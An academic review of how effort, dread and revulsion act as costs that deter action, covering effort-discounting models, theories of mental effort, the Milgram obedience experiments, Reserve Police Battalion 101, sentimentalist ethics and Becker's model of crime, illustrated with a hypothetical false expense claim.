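Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, tested mental and physical effort in the same 34 people. In the mental task, participants watched for a target in one stream of characters and had to switch to another stream whenever a cue appeared, one to six times per trial. In the physical task, they held a grip at one of six levels between 8% and 33% of their maximum. After practising, they chose repeatedly between the lowest level of effort for one credit and a higher level for two to ten credits. They chose the higher level less often as the effort rose and more often as the credits rose.

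Several precautions help isolate effort from other costs. Every trial in both tasks lasted 14 seconds, so harder options did not take longer. Participants' success rates in practice did not predict their choices, which makes fear of failure an unlikely explanation. Participants carried out only ten of their choices, picked at random, after making all of them, so fatigue had little chance to build up while they were choosing.

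### The shape of the discount

A discounting function gives the value of a reward at each level of effort. Let R be the reward, E the effort and k a number that is larger for people who dislike effort more. Three simple functions are:

- linear: value = R − kE
- hyperbolic: value = R / (1 + kE)
- parabolic: value = R − kE²

With k at 1, a reward of 10 loses value as follows.

| Effort (E) | Linear | Hyperbolic | Parabolic |
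|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | −6 |

The linear function assigns the same cost to each unit of effort. The hyperbolic function assigns most of the cost to the first unit, whereas the parabolic function assigns little to the first unit and progressively more to each later one.

Suppose that E is 3 and k is 1 in the parabolic function, and that an easy option worth 2 is also available. In the basic rule, C is then 9 and V is 2. A reward of 10 is worth 1 after subtracting the effort cost, so the person takes the easy option. A reward of 12 is worth 3, so she does the hard task. At 11 she is indifferent. The task is just as hard at 12 as at 10, and she dislikes it just as much, but the higher reward outweighs the effort cost and the value of the easy option combined. Someone with a k of 0.5 has an effort cost of only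 4.5 and accepts any reward above 6.5.

Under the parabolic and linear functions, the value of a hard task can fall below zero, so a person may decline it even if she has nothing else to do. Under the hyperbolic function, the value shrinks but stays positive, so effort deters only people with a better alternative. Because the parabolic function squares effort, one large exertion also lowers the value more than several small ones do. An effort of 3 squares to 9, while the squares of three efforts of 1 add up to only 3, provided that the person recovers in between. The effort of a laborious fraud may therefore deter someone less if she can do the work in short sittings.

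For physical effort, the evidence mostly favours a cost curve that starts gently and then steepens. Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, had 23 people choose between rewards that required grips of different strengths, held for 12 seconds. In another session, the same people chose between rewards with delays of up to 75 weeks. A hyperbola best described their choices about delay. Their choices about effort were better described by an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at low effort, steep in the middle and flatter again near the limit of a person's strength. It correctly predicted 84% of these choices, against 77% for the hyperbola. A parabola also fitted the effort choices clearly better than the hyperbola did. Earlier, Hartmann and colleagues (2013) had found that a parabola best fitted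 the choices of 18 of 24 people deciding whether to exert physical effort.

Klein-Flügge and colleagues left open whether effort subtracts an amount from a reward's value or reduces that value by a proportion. Their S-shaped curve reduces it by a proportion, which cannot make a reward worse than nothing. The success of curves that fall slowly at first therefore does not settle whether effort can make a reward worse than nothing.

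How mental effort reduces the value of a reward is less clear. Chong and colleagues compared 36 models of choices about gripping and switching attention, varying the curves and whether the two tasks shared parameters. The best model used a parabola for gripping and a hyperbola for switching attention, with a separate k for each. The two values of k had a correlation of 0.22, which was not statistically significant, so a person's dislike of gripping was a poor guide to their dislike of switching attention. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation. The group as a whole accepted mental and physical work at about the same rate, so the averages did not show this difference.

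Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017), in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, reached a different result with 114 people and a paper questionnaire. Participants chose between a smaller sum for no effort and a larger sum for either up to 150 squeezes of a gripping device or up to 150 additions of three four-digit numbers. The payoffs were hypothetical, and so was the effort, apart from a short practice. Of the seven functions compared, R − kEˢ, with the exponent s free to vary, fit best for both kinds of effort. This function is linear when s = 1 and parabolic when s = 2.

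From this fit, Białaszek and colleagues concluded that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Their estimates for individuals only partly support this. For payoffs of 80 and 400 Polish zlotys, the median exponent was below 1, so for the typical participant each further unit added slightly less cost than the last. The median rose above 1 only for a payoff of 3,000 zlotys. Some of the disagreement with the grip experiments may be due to the method, because 150 squeezes require more repetitions than 30 but no more force.

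The questionnaire also suggests that the monetary cost of effort rises with the payoff. The exponential curve fitted to the median answers implies that 150 additions lowered the value of an 80-zloty payoff by about 36 zlotys, a 400-zloty payoff by about 118, and a 3,000-zloty payoff by about 390. The reduction was a smaller share of the larger payoffs, so they still made the work more attractive. If real choices follow this pattern, a cost of effort estimated from small rewards will be too low for large ones.

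### Working against a deadline

In these experiments, participants earn a reward for each exertion separately. Much real effort is rewarded only when a task is complete, like an essay or a tax return. Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of effort in *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*. On each of eight trials, participants chose between a weak grip for more coins and a strong grip for fewer. Stronger grips moved them further towards a goal, and they kept their coins only if they reached it by the eighth trial.

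The researchers defined deadline pressure as the work remaining divided by the time remaining. Someone with 40 units of progress to make and four trials left is under a pressure of 10, and with two trials left the pressure is 20. Participants chose the strong grip more often as the pressure rose. In outline, the best-fitting model gives each option the value

R + kPE,

where P is the pressure and k is now the person's sensitivity to it. Let k be 0.1, and compare a strong grip (effort 6, two coins) with a weak one (effort 3, five coins). At a pressure of 10, both options are worth 8. At 20 the strong grip wins by 14 to 11, and at 5 the weak one wins by 6.5 to 5. In the first study, with 30 participants, the model predicted about 74% of choices.

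The same 30 people had avoided effort in an ordinary task without a goal, and they avoided it again once they had reached the goal. When the researchers fitted the parabolic function to choices in the deadline task, the estimate of k was zero for all but one participant.

People could have a k of zero and still dislike squeezing, because effort and progress went together in this task and the value of progress could have hidden the cost of effort. A fourth study supports this reading. It removed the effort and asked people to choose between more money and more progress, and deadline pressure affected their choices in broadly the same way. In terms of the basic rule, the deadline seems to have raised B, while the dislike of effort remained in C. A burden that deters someone on an ordinary day may therefore not deter her just before a deadline.

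### How fast to work

When nobody sets a deadline, an agent has to choose its own pace. Working fast is tiring and working slowly takes up time. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2007), in *Tonic Dopamine*, modelled this choice for an animal such as a rat pressing a lever for food. If the rat takes t seconds over a press, the press costs

C/t + rt.

Here C measures how tiring it is to hurry, and r is the average reward that the rat earns per second in its surroundings. The first term is the effort, which grows as t shrinks. The second is the opportunity cost of the time. The total is smallest where its slope, −C/t² + r, is zero, which gives a best delay of

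t = √(C/r).

With C at 4 and r at 1, the rat should take two seconds, at a total cost of 4. Taking either one second or four seconds would cost 5.

Suppose food becomes plentiful and r rises to 4. The best delay falls to one second, but the lowest possible cost of a press rises to 8, so a press that brings a reward of 6 is no longer worth making. A richer environment therefore makes the rat quicker and choosier. The rat should also hurry through acts that bring no food, because every second has become more valuable. Niv and colleagues proposed that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, represents r.

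The square root comes from assuming that the cost of hurrying is proportional to 1/t. If the cost were proportional to 1/t², the best delay would be the cube root of 2C/r. The rat would still speed up as r rose, so that prediction is safer than the exact formula.

### Why hard thinking is unpleasant

Gripping a handle is costly for an obvious reason: it tires the muscles. Hard thinking uses little more energy than daydreaming, yet people give up money to avoid it. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* frames this puzzle as a question about what exactly people use up when they think hard.

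In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argue that mental effort has an opportunity cost. Some mental capacities, especially those that direct attention and hold information in mind, can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task means giving up their next-best use. In this theory, the feeling of effort is how a person experiences the comparison between the current task and that alternative, and it encourages her to switch. The alternative can be as simple as daydreaming. According to *Feeling the force*, a demanding memory task should feel more effortful than an easy one because it leaves less room to daydream. That would fit the card-players, who had to stay for an hour whichever deck they chose.

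Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, object that large opportunity costs often produce no feeling of effort. A child who watches television instead of doing her homework gives up a good deal and risks a telling-off the next day, yet watching television feels effortless and doing the homework feels hard. A defender could reply that only the homework makes heavy use of the scarce capacities. But then the kind of activity accounts for the feeling, and the theory still has to explain why that kind of activity feels hard.

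They also argue that cost-based theories can't treat mental and physical effort alike. A difficult book stops feeling effortful once it becomes absorbing, even if the television programme the reader is missing is as good as before. But if a cyclist riding up a steep hill to a party learns that Beyoncé has turned up, pedalling still takes effort, even though the party is now much more attractive. Mental effort therefore seems to reflect the cost relative to the benefit, while physical effort seems to reflect the cost alone. This second argument is a bigger problem for a single theory of both kinds of effort than for an account of mental effort only.

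Holton and Holton propose instead that people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as pain, hunger, boredom or fatigue, that is pushing them towards some behaviour. A tired runner feels effort while she keeps going and stops feeling it when she sits down, though her legs are still tired. If they are right, the unpleasant signal may deter people more than the effort of resisting it does. *Mental effort and discomfort* offers some support. People's ratings of their discomfort and effort during a memory task were closely related, but only discomfort predicted whether they were willing to repeat the task.

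Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) suggest in *The Expected Value of Control* that the brain decides how much mental effort to invest by selecting the kind and intensity of control with the highest expected value. This value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, minus a cost that rises with the intensity of control.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10. With no control, the chance of success is 50% and the cost is 0. Moderate control raises the chance to 80% at a cost of 2, and intense control raises it to 90% at a cost of 5. The expected values after subtracting these costs are 5, 6 and 4, so moderate control is best. If the answer is worth 40, the expected values become 20, 30 and 31, so intense control is slightly better than moderate control. The theory thus accounts for people who try harder when more is at stake, and for people who don't try when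 control would hardly improve their chances.

The theory's weak point is that its formula assumes control is costly without explaining why. A researcher who can choose the cost function after seeing the data can make the formula fit almost any behaviour, so the theory cannot be falsified without an independent measure of the cost. Opportunity costs could provide one, in which case the two theories would complement each other.

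An older idea is that mental work uses up a resource. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* contrasts models based on this idea with cost-benefit models, in which people withdraw effort because another activity has become more worthwhile. The best-known resource model is ego depletion, which Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998. It holds that acts of self-control draw on the same limited supply, so people who have just resisted a temptation will give up on a puzzle sooner.

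The theory has fared badly in replication. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had repeated one such experiment with more than 2,000 participants and found an average effect close to zero. A more general objection applies even where fatigue is real. Money can restore tired people's performance, as Massar and colleagues noted, which would be strange if those people had run out of fuel.

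Resource theorists can answer that people conserve a resource long before it runs out, and that a reward may persuade them to use more of it. More recently, they have also looked for a physical trace of mental work. Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had people do demanding or easy mental tasks for most of a day. Those given the demanding tasks built up more glutamate, another chemical messenger, in part of the prefrontal cortex, and shifted towards choices that paid sooner and took less effort. This is suggestive, but the build-up may not have caused the change in preferences.

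These theories make different predictions about when tedium will deter someone from fraud. If mental effort is an opportunity cost, an employee with nothing better to do should mind filling in a false expense form less than one who has something enjoyable to do instead. If effort reflects a depleted resource, an employee should mind the form less after a night's sleep. The expected value of control rises with the sum at stake and with how much being careful improves the chance of success, so a form that is easy to fill in correctly calls for little control and does little to deter fraud.

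### Effort spent for other people

Effort is a burden whatever the act is for, so it deters good acts as well as bad ones. Lockwood, Hamonet and colleagues (2017), in *Prosocial apathy for helping others when effort is required*, had people choose between resting for a small reward and squeezing a grip device for a larger one. The reward went to the participant on some trials and to another person on others. Participants were less willing to do high-effort work for the other person than for themselves. When they did choose to work for the other person, they squeezed less hard.

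The results held whether or not the other person was anonymous, and whether the work earned a reward or avoided a loss. This may be because effort deters people more when someone else benefits (a higher k), or because people care less about a stranger's money (a lower R). A lower R should produce some reluctance at every level of effort, but the reluctance was concentrated in the harder work, which favours the explanation based on k.

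Time pressure can greatly reduce how often people help. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a theological seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those who were due at once and 10% of those who were already late. Some students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. They helped more often than students with another topic, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only 40 students the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

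In the basic rule, hurry raised V, the value of what the students would give up by stopping, rather than making helping seem wrong. But part of that value may have been moral, because someone was waiting for them. Darley and Batson thought that some of the students were torn between the man in the doorway and the person they had promised to help. A later experiment by Batson and colleagues (1978) supports this, since being late reduced helping mainly among students who believed that the experimenter badly needed their data. Hurry may also have kept some of the students in the original study from taking in what they saw. Darley and Batson's study is therefore better evidence that small practical circumstances can override a moral motive than that time alone is the cause.

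A long expense form deters false claims, but it also deters a colleague who is owed money for a dinner.

### When effort adds value

People climb mountains and solve crosswords for fun. Someone might conclude from these cases, and the others that Inzlicht and colleagues reviewed, that effort isn't a cost.

Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, answer with a model in which effort is a cost and a benefit at once. The value of a reward x that requires effort E is

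x × [1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂].

The δ₁ term is the benefit of effort, and the δ₂ term is its cost. Each δ sets the strength of its effect, and each γ sets how that effect changes as effort grows. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, determines how much the benefit counts relative to the cost.

Suppose all the δs and γs are 2 and effort, E, runs from 0 to 1. With ω at 0.2, the bracket becomes 1 − 1.2E², so a mug worth 15 zlotys at zero effort is worth 10.50 at half the maximum effort. With ω at 0.8, the bracket becomes 1 + 1.2E², and the same mug is worth 19.50 at that effort. If the two γs differ, the value can rise with effort at first and then fall, as it would for someone who enjoys a short walk to a café but dislikes a long one.

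To test the model, the researchers offered 91 people repeated choices between money and a mug linked to climbing 45 to 270 stairs. Some participants considered the stairs they would have to climb to get the mug. Others were asked to think of the mug as already theirs, earned by climbing the stairs. One version was entirely hypothetical. In the other, participants used a stair-climbing machine beforehand, saw the actual mug and received the result of one of their choices.

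When the mug was real, people were less likely to choose it the more stairs they still had to climb, and more likely to choose it the more stairs they had already climbed. Individuals varied a great deal. When the climb lay ahead, the mug steadily lost value with effort in 41% of cases and steadily gained value in 8%. When the climb was over, the figures were 25% and 16%. In all the other cases, the mug's value rose with effort at some points and fell at others.

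The model predicted choices better than seven alternatives, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Marcowski and colleagues acknowledge that the "real" version was not fully real. Everyone had climbed the same 270 steps before making any choices, and the numbers of stairs in the choices did not correspond to separate climbs. The reversal therefore shows how people value a mug they associate with past work, and only indirectly how they value the result of work they have just done.

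Effort most often counts as a cost, and so as a restraint, when a person is still deciding whether to start. Once she has done the work, it may make her value the result more. People similarly place more value on furniture they have assembled themselves, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. Someone who has spent an hour forging receipts may therefore be more attached to the false claim than someone who found them ready-made, apart from having less work left to do.

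The prospect of effort can also attract people. Marcowski and colleagues cite evidence that people give more to charity when they expect the fundraising event to involve discomfort or exertion, which is known as the martyrdom effect. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) point to boredom as another exception to the tendency to avoid mental effort. Working out how to get a false dinner claim past the auditors might interest a bored employee, though a long expense form is unlikely to.

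## Stress, fear and revulsion as costs

Stress, fear and revulsion can deter a person from acting, just as effort does. Lying to an auditor's face can be frightening, for example, and some acts make people feel sick. These feelings are harder to classify as moral or non-moral than effort is, because fear of dismissal and horror at one's own conduct may feel much the same.

### Dread before the outcome

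In expected-utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, utility normally depends only on final outcomes. The employee's expected penalty of $20 therefore has the same effect whether she learns the outcome in a minute or in a month. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the theory so that utility also depends on what people feel while they wait, such as hope or anxiety.

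For the employee with the ten-minute form, a simple version of the idea is

value of filing = B − C − pF − T × a(p),

where F is the fine, p is the chance of paying it, T is the number of weeks until the auditors decide, and a(p) is how unpleasant a week under that risk would be. B is $60, C is $3 and pF is $20. Suppose the auditors take four weeks and each week of worry is as bad as losing $10. Filing is then worth −$3, so she reads her book instead. If the auditors decided on the same day, filing would be worth $37 and she would go ahead, although the fine and the chance of paying it had not changed.

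Caplin and Leahy show that anticipatory feelings can also make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose that on Monday the employee considers lying to the auditor on Friday. The lie would bring her a net $20 on the day, but dreading it all week would be as bad for her as losing $30, so she plans not to lie and has a calm week. By Friday the week has passed without dread, the lie is still worth $20, and she changes her mind. Such dread therefore deters planned wrongdoing more than impulsive wrongdoing.

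Fear also deters useful acts. NYU's *Anticipatory Utility* page describes a model of AIDS policy in which people avoid the test because they fear it, not because they think testing is wrong. But anticipated guilt fits the formula as well as anticipated fear does. An employee who expects four weeks of guilt at $10 a week makes the same choice as one who expects four weeks of worry at the same rate, so the formula can't be used to tell which of them has a moral inhibition.

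### Acts that keep a bad value

Dread depends on a forecast, but an act can also repel someone who expects nothing bad to come of it. Cushman (2013) explains this with a distinction from reinforcement learning. A model-based learner knows what its acts lead to, and chooses by comparing the expected outcomes. A model-free learner stores only a value for each act in each situation, based on what has followed that act in the past. After each experience it updates the stored value:

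new value = old value + α × (result − old value),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it learns.

Suppose a small child hits other children, and each time the crying and scolding that follow are worth −10 to him. With a learning rate α of 0.2 and a starting value of 0, ten such episodes bring the stored value of hitting to about −8.9. If hitting then became harmless, the first blow would raise the value only to −7.1, and ten would raise it to about −1. A model-based learner would lose its aversion to hitting as soon as it learned of the change.

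Experiments with rats show the same persistence for rewards. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back in the apparatus. Under some conditions the rat presses the lever again, but under others it doesn't, as if it knew that the lever only produces food. Rats therefore seem to learn in both ways.

Stored values depend on the situation, since swinging a hammer at a nail has a different history of outcomes from swinging it at a shin. People can learn these values from watching others and from instruction as well as from personal experience. The values attach mainly to actions and much less to omissions, and Cushman suggests this partly explains why people condemn poisoning someone more than withholding the antidote.

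Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third system to the model-based and model-free ones, a Pavlovian system that suppresses action when something bad is expected. She compares the three systems to experts who each vote on what to do. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. For illustration, the model-based value of pushing might be +4, for the net lives saved, the model-free value −3 and the Pavlovian value −2. These add up to −1, against 0 for doing nothing, and a softmax rule with β at 1 gives a 27% chance of pushing. If the man is instead standing on a trapdoor, and a switch will drop him onto the track, the values might be +4, 0 and −1. The chance of acting is then 95%, although the same people live and die. People approve of using the switch far more often than of pushing the man.

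In the basic rule, a stored negative value belongs in C even when it is out of date. For example, if an auditor once humiliated an employee, the employee may still feel queasy about the expense form after the firm has abolished audits.

### Pretend violence

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested whether harmful-looking acts cause bodily stress in people who know the acts are harmless. They asked one group to hit a man's shin with a hammer, smash his hand with a rock, fire a gun in his face, draw a knife across his throat and smack a baby against a table. The shin was a plastic pipe under a trouser leg, the hand and the knife were rubber, the gun was a metal replica and the baby was a doll. The experimenter described each act beforehand and stressed that it would hurt nobody. A second group watched someone else perform the same acts. A third group made similar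 movements in acts that looked harmless, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf.

Participants thought about each act for a minute before it took place. The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is 80 times the average blood pressure divided by the heart's output of blood. It rises when blood vessels constrict, as they tend to do under threat. The average changes from the resting level were as follows.

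| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed harmful-looking acts | 75 | 47 |
| Watched harmful-looking acts | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

The performers differed from both other groups even before the first act. Cushman and colleagues argue that if imagined harm to the victim had caused the stress, the watchers should have been as stressed as the performers. They conclude that people are averse to the act itself, as well as concerned for victims.

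Performers and watchers reported similar increases in negative feeling and differed only in how their blood vessels responded. That difference was only modestly significant, and the researchers had no usable bodily data for 33 of the 108 participants because of faulty equipment, mistakes and implausible readings.

A bigger gap is that no group did something harmless but awkward to another person, such as putting a silly hat on him. The people who hammered imaginary nails had no victim in front of them, so some of the performers' stress may have been embarrassment. The experiment also did not measure restraint. The analysis excluded the one participant who declined every act, and the others performed at least some of the acts despite the stress.

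Participants could hardly have believed that hitting a plastic pipe was wrong. A moral inhibition requires such a belief, so to the extent that their stress was an aversion to the act, it counts as a practical cost.

### Milgram's obedience studies

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), the participants believed they were hurting someone. Milgram recruited 40 men for what he called a study of memory. Each man read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time to 450. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks. At 300 and 315 volts he pounded on the wall, and after that he was silent. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, with up to four increasingly firm prompts.

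In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 participants went to 450 volts, although psychology students who read a description of it had predicted that about 1% of people would. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and one had such a violent seizure that Milgram stopped the session.

The men had already earned their $4.50 by turning up, so greed does not explain their obedience. They showed several signs of a moral inhibition. They insisted afterwards that they were not sadists, and according to the Open University, many of those who obeyed sighed with relief or shook their heads in apparent regret. But someone forced to do something merely disgusting might also sigh with relief when it ended. In a later version, reported in Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974), another person operated the switch while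 the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Having someone else do the unpleasant part removed most of the resistance, which is what one would expect if the resistance were a practical cost, or if it came from a moral rule that covers only what a person does with his own hands.

The timing of the refusals is similarly ambiguous. Nine of the 14 men who refused did so right after the learner pounded on the wall. Only five of the 31 who continued past that point stopped later, although the shocks grew stronger. The pounding was upsetting to hear, but it was also the first sign that the learner wanted to get out, which is a moral reason to stop.

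Distress was not necessary for refusal either. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes a woman who declined to go on because she "did not want to be responsible for any harm to him". She was courteous and showed no tension. Her refusal is a clearer case of moral inhibition than a trembling man's, because she showed little stress that could explain it.

Psychologists still disagree about why the others continued, and how to classify the distress depends on the explanation. Milgram eventually proposed that people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. They would then still have a moral inhibition, but it would no longer apply to what they were doing. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this account increasingly unconvincing. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely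 an examiner* describes another explanation, that openly defying an authority breaks a social norm and makes a person look bad. If so, refusing had a practical cost that outweighed the moral inhibition.

Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, start from the idea that people continue because they identify with the scientific project. Participants would then be putting up with the distress for the sake of something they thought worthwhile. In two of their online studies, people followed unpleasant instructions for longer when the research was presented as neuroscience than when it was presented as social science, but a third study did not replicate the effect.

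Researchers also dispute whether participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram reported that they rated the painfulness of the last shocks at 13.4 on average on a 14-point scale. Using records from his archive, Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse. People who fired a replica gun also showed bodily stress, so the trembling of Milgram's participants doesn't by itself prove that they expected to do harm.

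### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a history of a German police battalion, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, that murdered Jews in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942, in the village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp told his men they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped forward. Others asked for release or slipped away once the shooting began, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads dropped out. The rest continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

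When prosecutors questioned the men in the 1960s, most of those who had stopped shooting gave physical revulsion as their reason. They had fired at close range and had been covered in blood and bone fragments. Few mentioned any ethical or political principle.

The battalion's later conduct suggests that much of this restraint depended on the burden of killing. Its work now consisted largely of clearing ghettos and forcing people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. At some massacres, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting. The policemen had much less contact with the killing and resisted taking part far less. When they had to shoot again, many had grown used to it, and some volunteered. A man who was sick at Józefów and later drove people onto trains to their deaths without complaint had probably been trying to avoid the distress of shooting people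 rather than to avoid doing wrong.

Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, by contrast, refused before he had seen any blood. When he learned of the plan the evening before, he said that he would not take part in an action in which defenceless women and children were shot, and he asked for a transfer. His objection was about the victims, but he also said later that he was able to refuse because he had a business at home and did not need a police career. Moral inhibition and the limited practical consequences of refusing both seem to have contributed to his decision.

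Browning allows that the men's revulsion may have come from humane instincts that they did not recognise as such, since they had little education and might not have put a principle into words. He adds that men who asked to stop killing usually gave weakness as their reason, rather than moral objection. Pleading weakness did not reproach the comrades who went on shooting or challenge the regime. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and police, said in a 1943 speech that a man whose nerves had failed could be pensioned off, but he made no such allowance for disobedience on principle.

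Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) uses many of the same records to argue that the killers were antisemites who thought the killing was right. He reads their revulsion as squeamishness about gore rather than moral objection. Browning gives more weight to conformity, deference to authority and the wish not to leave the dirty work to others. Goldhagen also sets aside statements that excuse the speaker unless other evidence supports them, whereas Browning thinks a careful historian can use some of them. A policeman who told a prosecutor that he had known the killing was wrong would have incriminated the men who had stayed, and perhaps himself. So the rarity of moral language in the files is only weak evidence that nobody had moral thoughts.

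### The sentimentalist objection

These cases suggest that stress may be only a practical cost. Stress burdens the agent, and it often accompanies acts that the agent approves of, such as a medical student's first dissection. People can also do what they consider wrong without feeling much. If stress and the belief that an act is wrong can each occur without the other, then someone held back only by stress would go ahead once it passed, with her opinion of the act unchanged, which is how a practical cost is defined.

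Sentimentalists in ethics deny that the feeling and the belief can be separated so neatly. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". Jesse Prinz, in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), holds that to believe an act is wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it, a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as guilt and anger. On this view, it is a mistake to subtract the feeling as a cost and then look for a separate moral inhibition, because the inhibition works through the feeling.

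Some psychological evidence favours the sentimentalists. *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) argues that people condemn harmful acts by others partly because they would find the acts aversive to perform themselves. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) separate this aversion from distress at the victim's suffering. In the studies Cushman reviews, participants rated how upset they would be by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife (a violent act without harm) and by seeing a footballer break his leg (harm without a violent act of their own). Aversion to the act strongly predicted whether they condemned sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Aversion to the outcome predicted this weakly or not at all.

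*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* reports that patients with dementia who were less averse to harming others also had less empathic concern, and that harm aversion was unrelated to the patients' capacity for planning and control.

Feeling and judgement are correlated but distinct, and they sometimes diverge. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, people who acted out a dilemma with a device that felt like a human body were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than people who only gave a moral judgement. If aversion to the act were the only deterrent, a more lifelike act should have made people less willing. One explanation is that seeing the victims made people give more weight to the deaths they could prevent.

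A sentimentalist can also accept that some stress is only a cost. For Prinz, a moral sentiment is a disposition that includes guilt afterwards and anger at others who do the same thing. A policeman who vomits after shooting someone, but doesn't mind when an auxiliary shoots the next person, has the nausea without the rest of the disposition. So even if moral judgements consist of feelings, one can still ask whether a particular restraint would survive without the immediate distress.

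### Sedatives, distance and habituation

Suppose the employee takes a sedative before meeting the auditor. If she now lies willingly, and her opinion of lying hasn't changed, fear had kept her honest. If she is calm and still refuses, something else restrains her. The courteous woman in Milgram's laboratory resembles this second case, since she was calm without a sedative and still refused.

A drug that reduces stress can also change moral judgement. Perkins, Leonard and colleagues reported in 2013 that lorazepam, a drug for anxiety, made people more willing to endorse harming others in moral dilemmas. Crockett cites an experiment in which raising serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, made people less willing to endorse such harm, and another in which stress had the same effect. Stress can therefore change what a person thinks is right as well as make an act unpleasant. A sedative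 is a fair test only if the experimenter also asks whether the sedated person still thinks the act is wrong. If she doesn't, a sentimentalist can say that the drug removed a moral inhibition.

Distance from the victim reduces the agent's exposure to the harm without changing the harm itself. Milgram varied this distance across versions of his experiment, with 40 participants in each.

| Position of the learner | Refused before 450 volts |
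|---|---|
| Next room, pounding on the wall | 14 |
| Next room, with audible protests | 15 |
| Same room | 24 |
| Same room, participant holds his hand on the shock plate | 28 |

About half of those who refused when the learner's hand was under their own would apparently have obeyed from the next room. Their refusal depended on being close to the learner, though closeness may also have made the wrong harder to ignore. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* used a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds, and found that killing from further away felt less bad. Cushman and colleagues suggest that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb may cause no aversion, because neither movement resembles an attack. Anyone who refuses to sign would then need another reason, such as the belief that torture is wrong.

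Habituation takes longer. If the aversion is a stored value, it should fade as the agent repeats the act without bad consequences for itself, as in the example of the child. Crockett thinks model-free values can be retrained but Pavlovian responses are fixed, so some of the aversion might remain. Cushman and colleagues found no significant decline in stress over their five pretend acts, though five different acts in one session are a poor test of habituation. The police battalion killed for more than a year, and revulsion restrained its men less and less. But the killing may also have changed their beliefs, since people often come to justify what they have repeatedly done. If a man stopped feeling sick and also stopped thinking the shootings were wrong, we can't tell from his later willingness to shoot which of the two had restrained him at first.

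## Costs in economic and game-theoretic models of deterrence

Economists who study deterrence usually don't specify what an offender feels or believes. They measure prison, paperwork and guilt on the same scale and ask how much of each would deter him. Biologists have analysed fights between animals in much the same way.

### Becker's offender

Gary Becker traced his theory of crime to a parking decision. He was running late to examine a student at Columbia University and could either pay for a car park or park illegally on the street. He estimated the chance and size of a fine, compared them with the price of the car park, and chose the street. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he applied the same reasoning to offenders in general.

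Let B be the gain from an offence, C the effort it takes, p the chance of punishment and F the size of the punishment. If the offender has nothing better to do and is neutral about risk, he offends when

B > C + pF.

Suppose a potential offender stands to gain 100 from an offence that has an effort cost of 20 and carries a 10% chance of a fine of 500. The expected fine is 50, which leaves an expected profit of 30, so he offends. If a better lock raises the effort cost to 60, the expected profit falls to −10 and he doesn't. Raising the fine to 900, or the chance of punishment to 18%, would have had the same effect. The lock doesn't change his opinion of the offence, and he would still offend if the gain were above 110.

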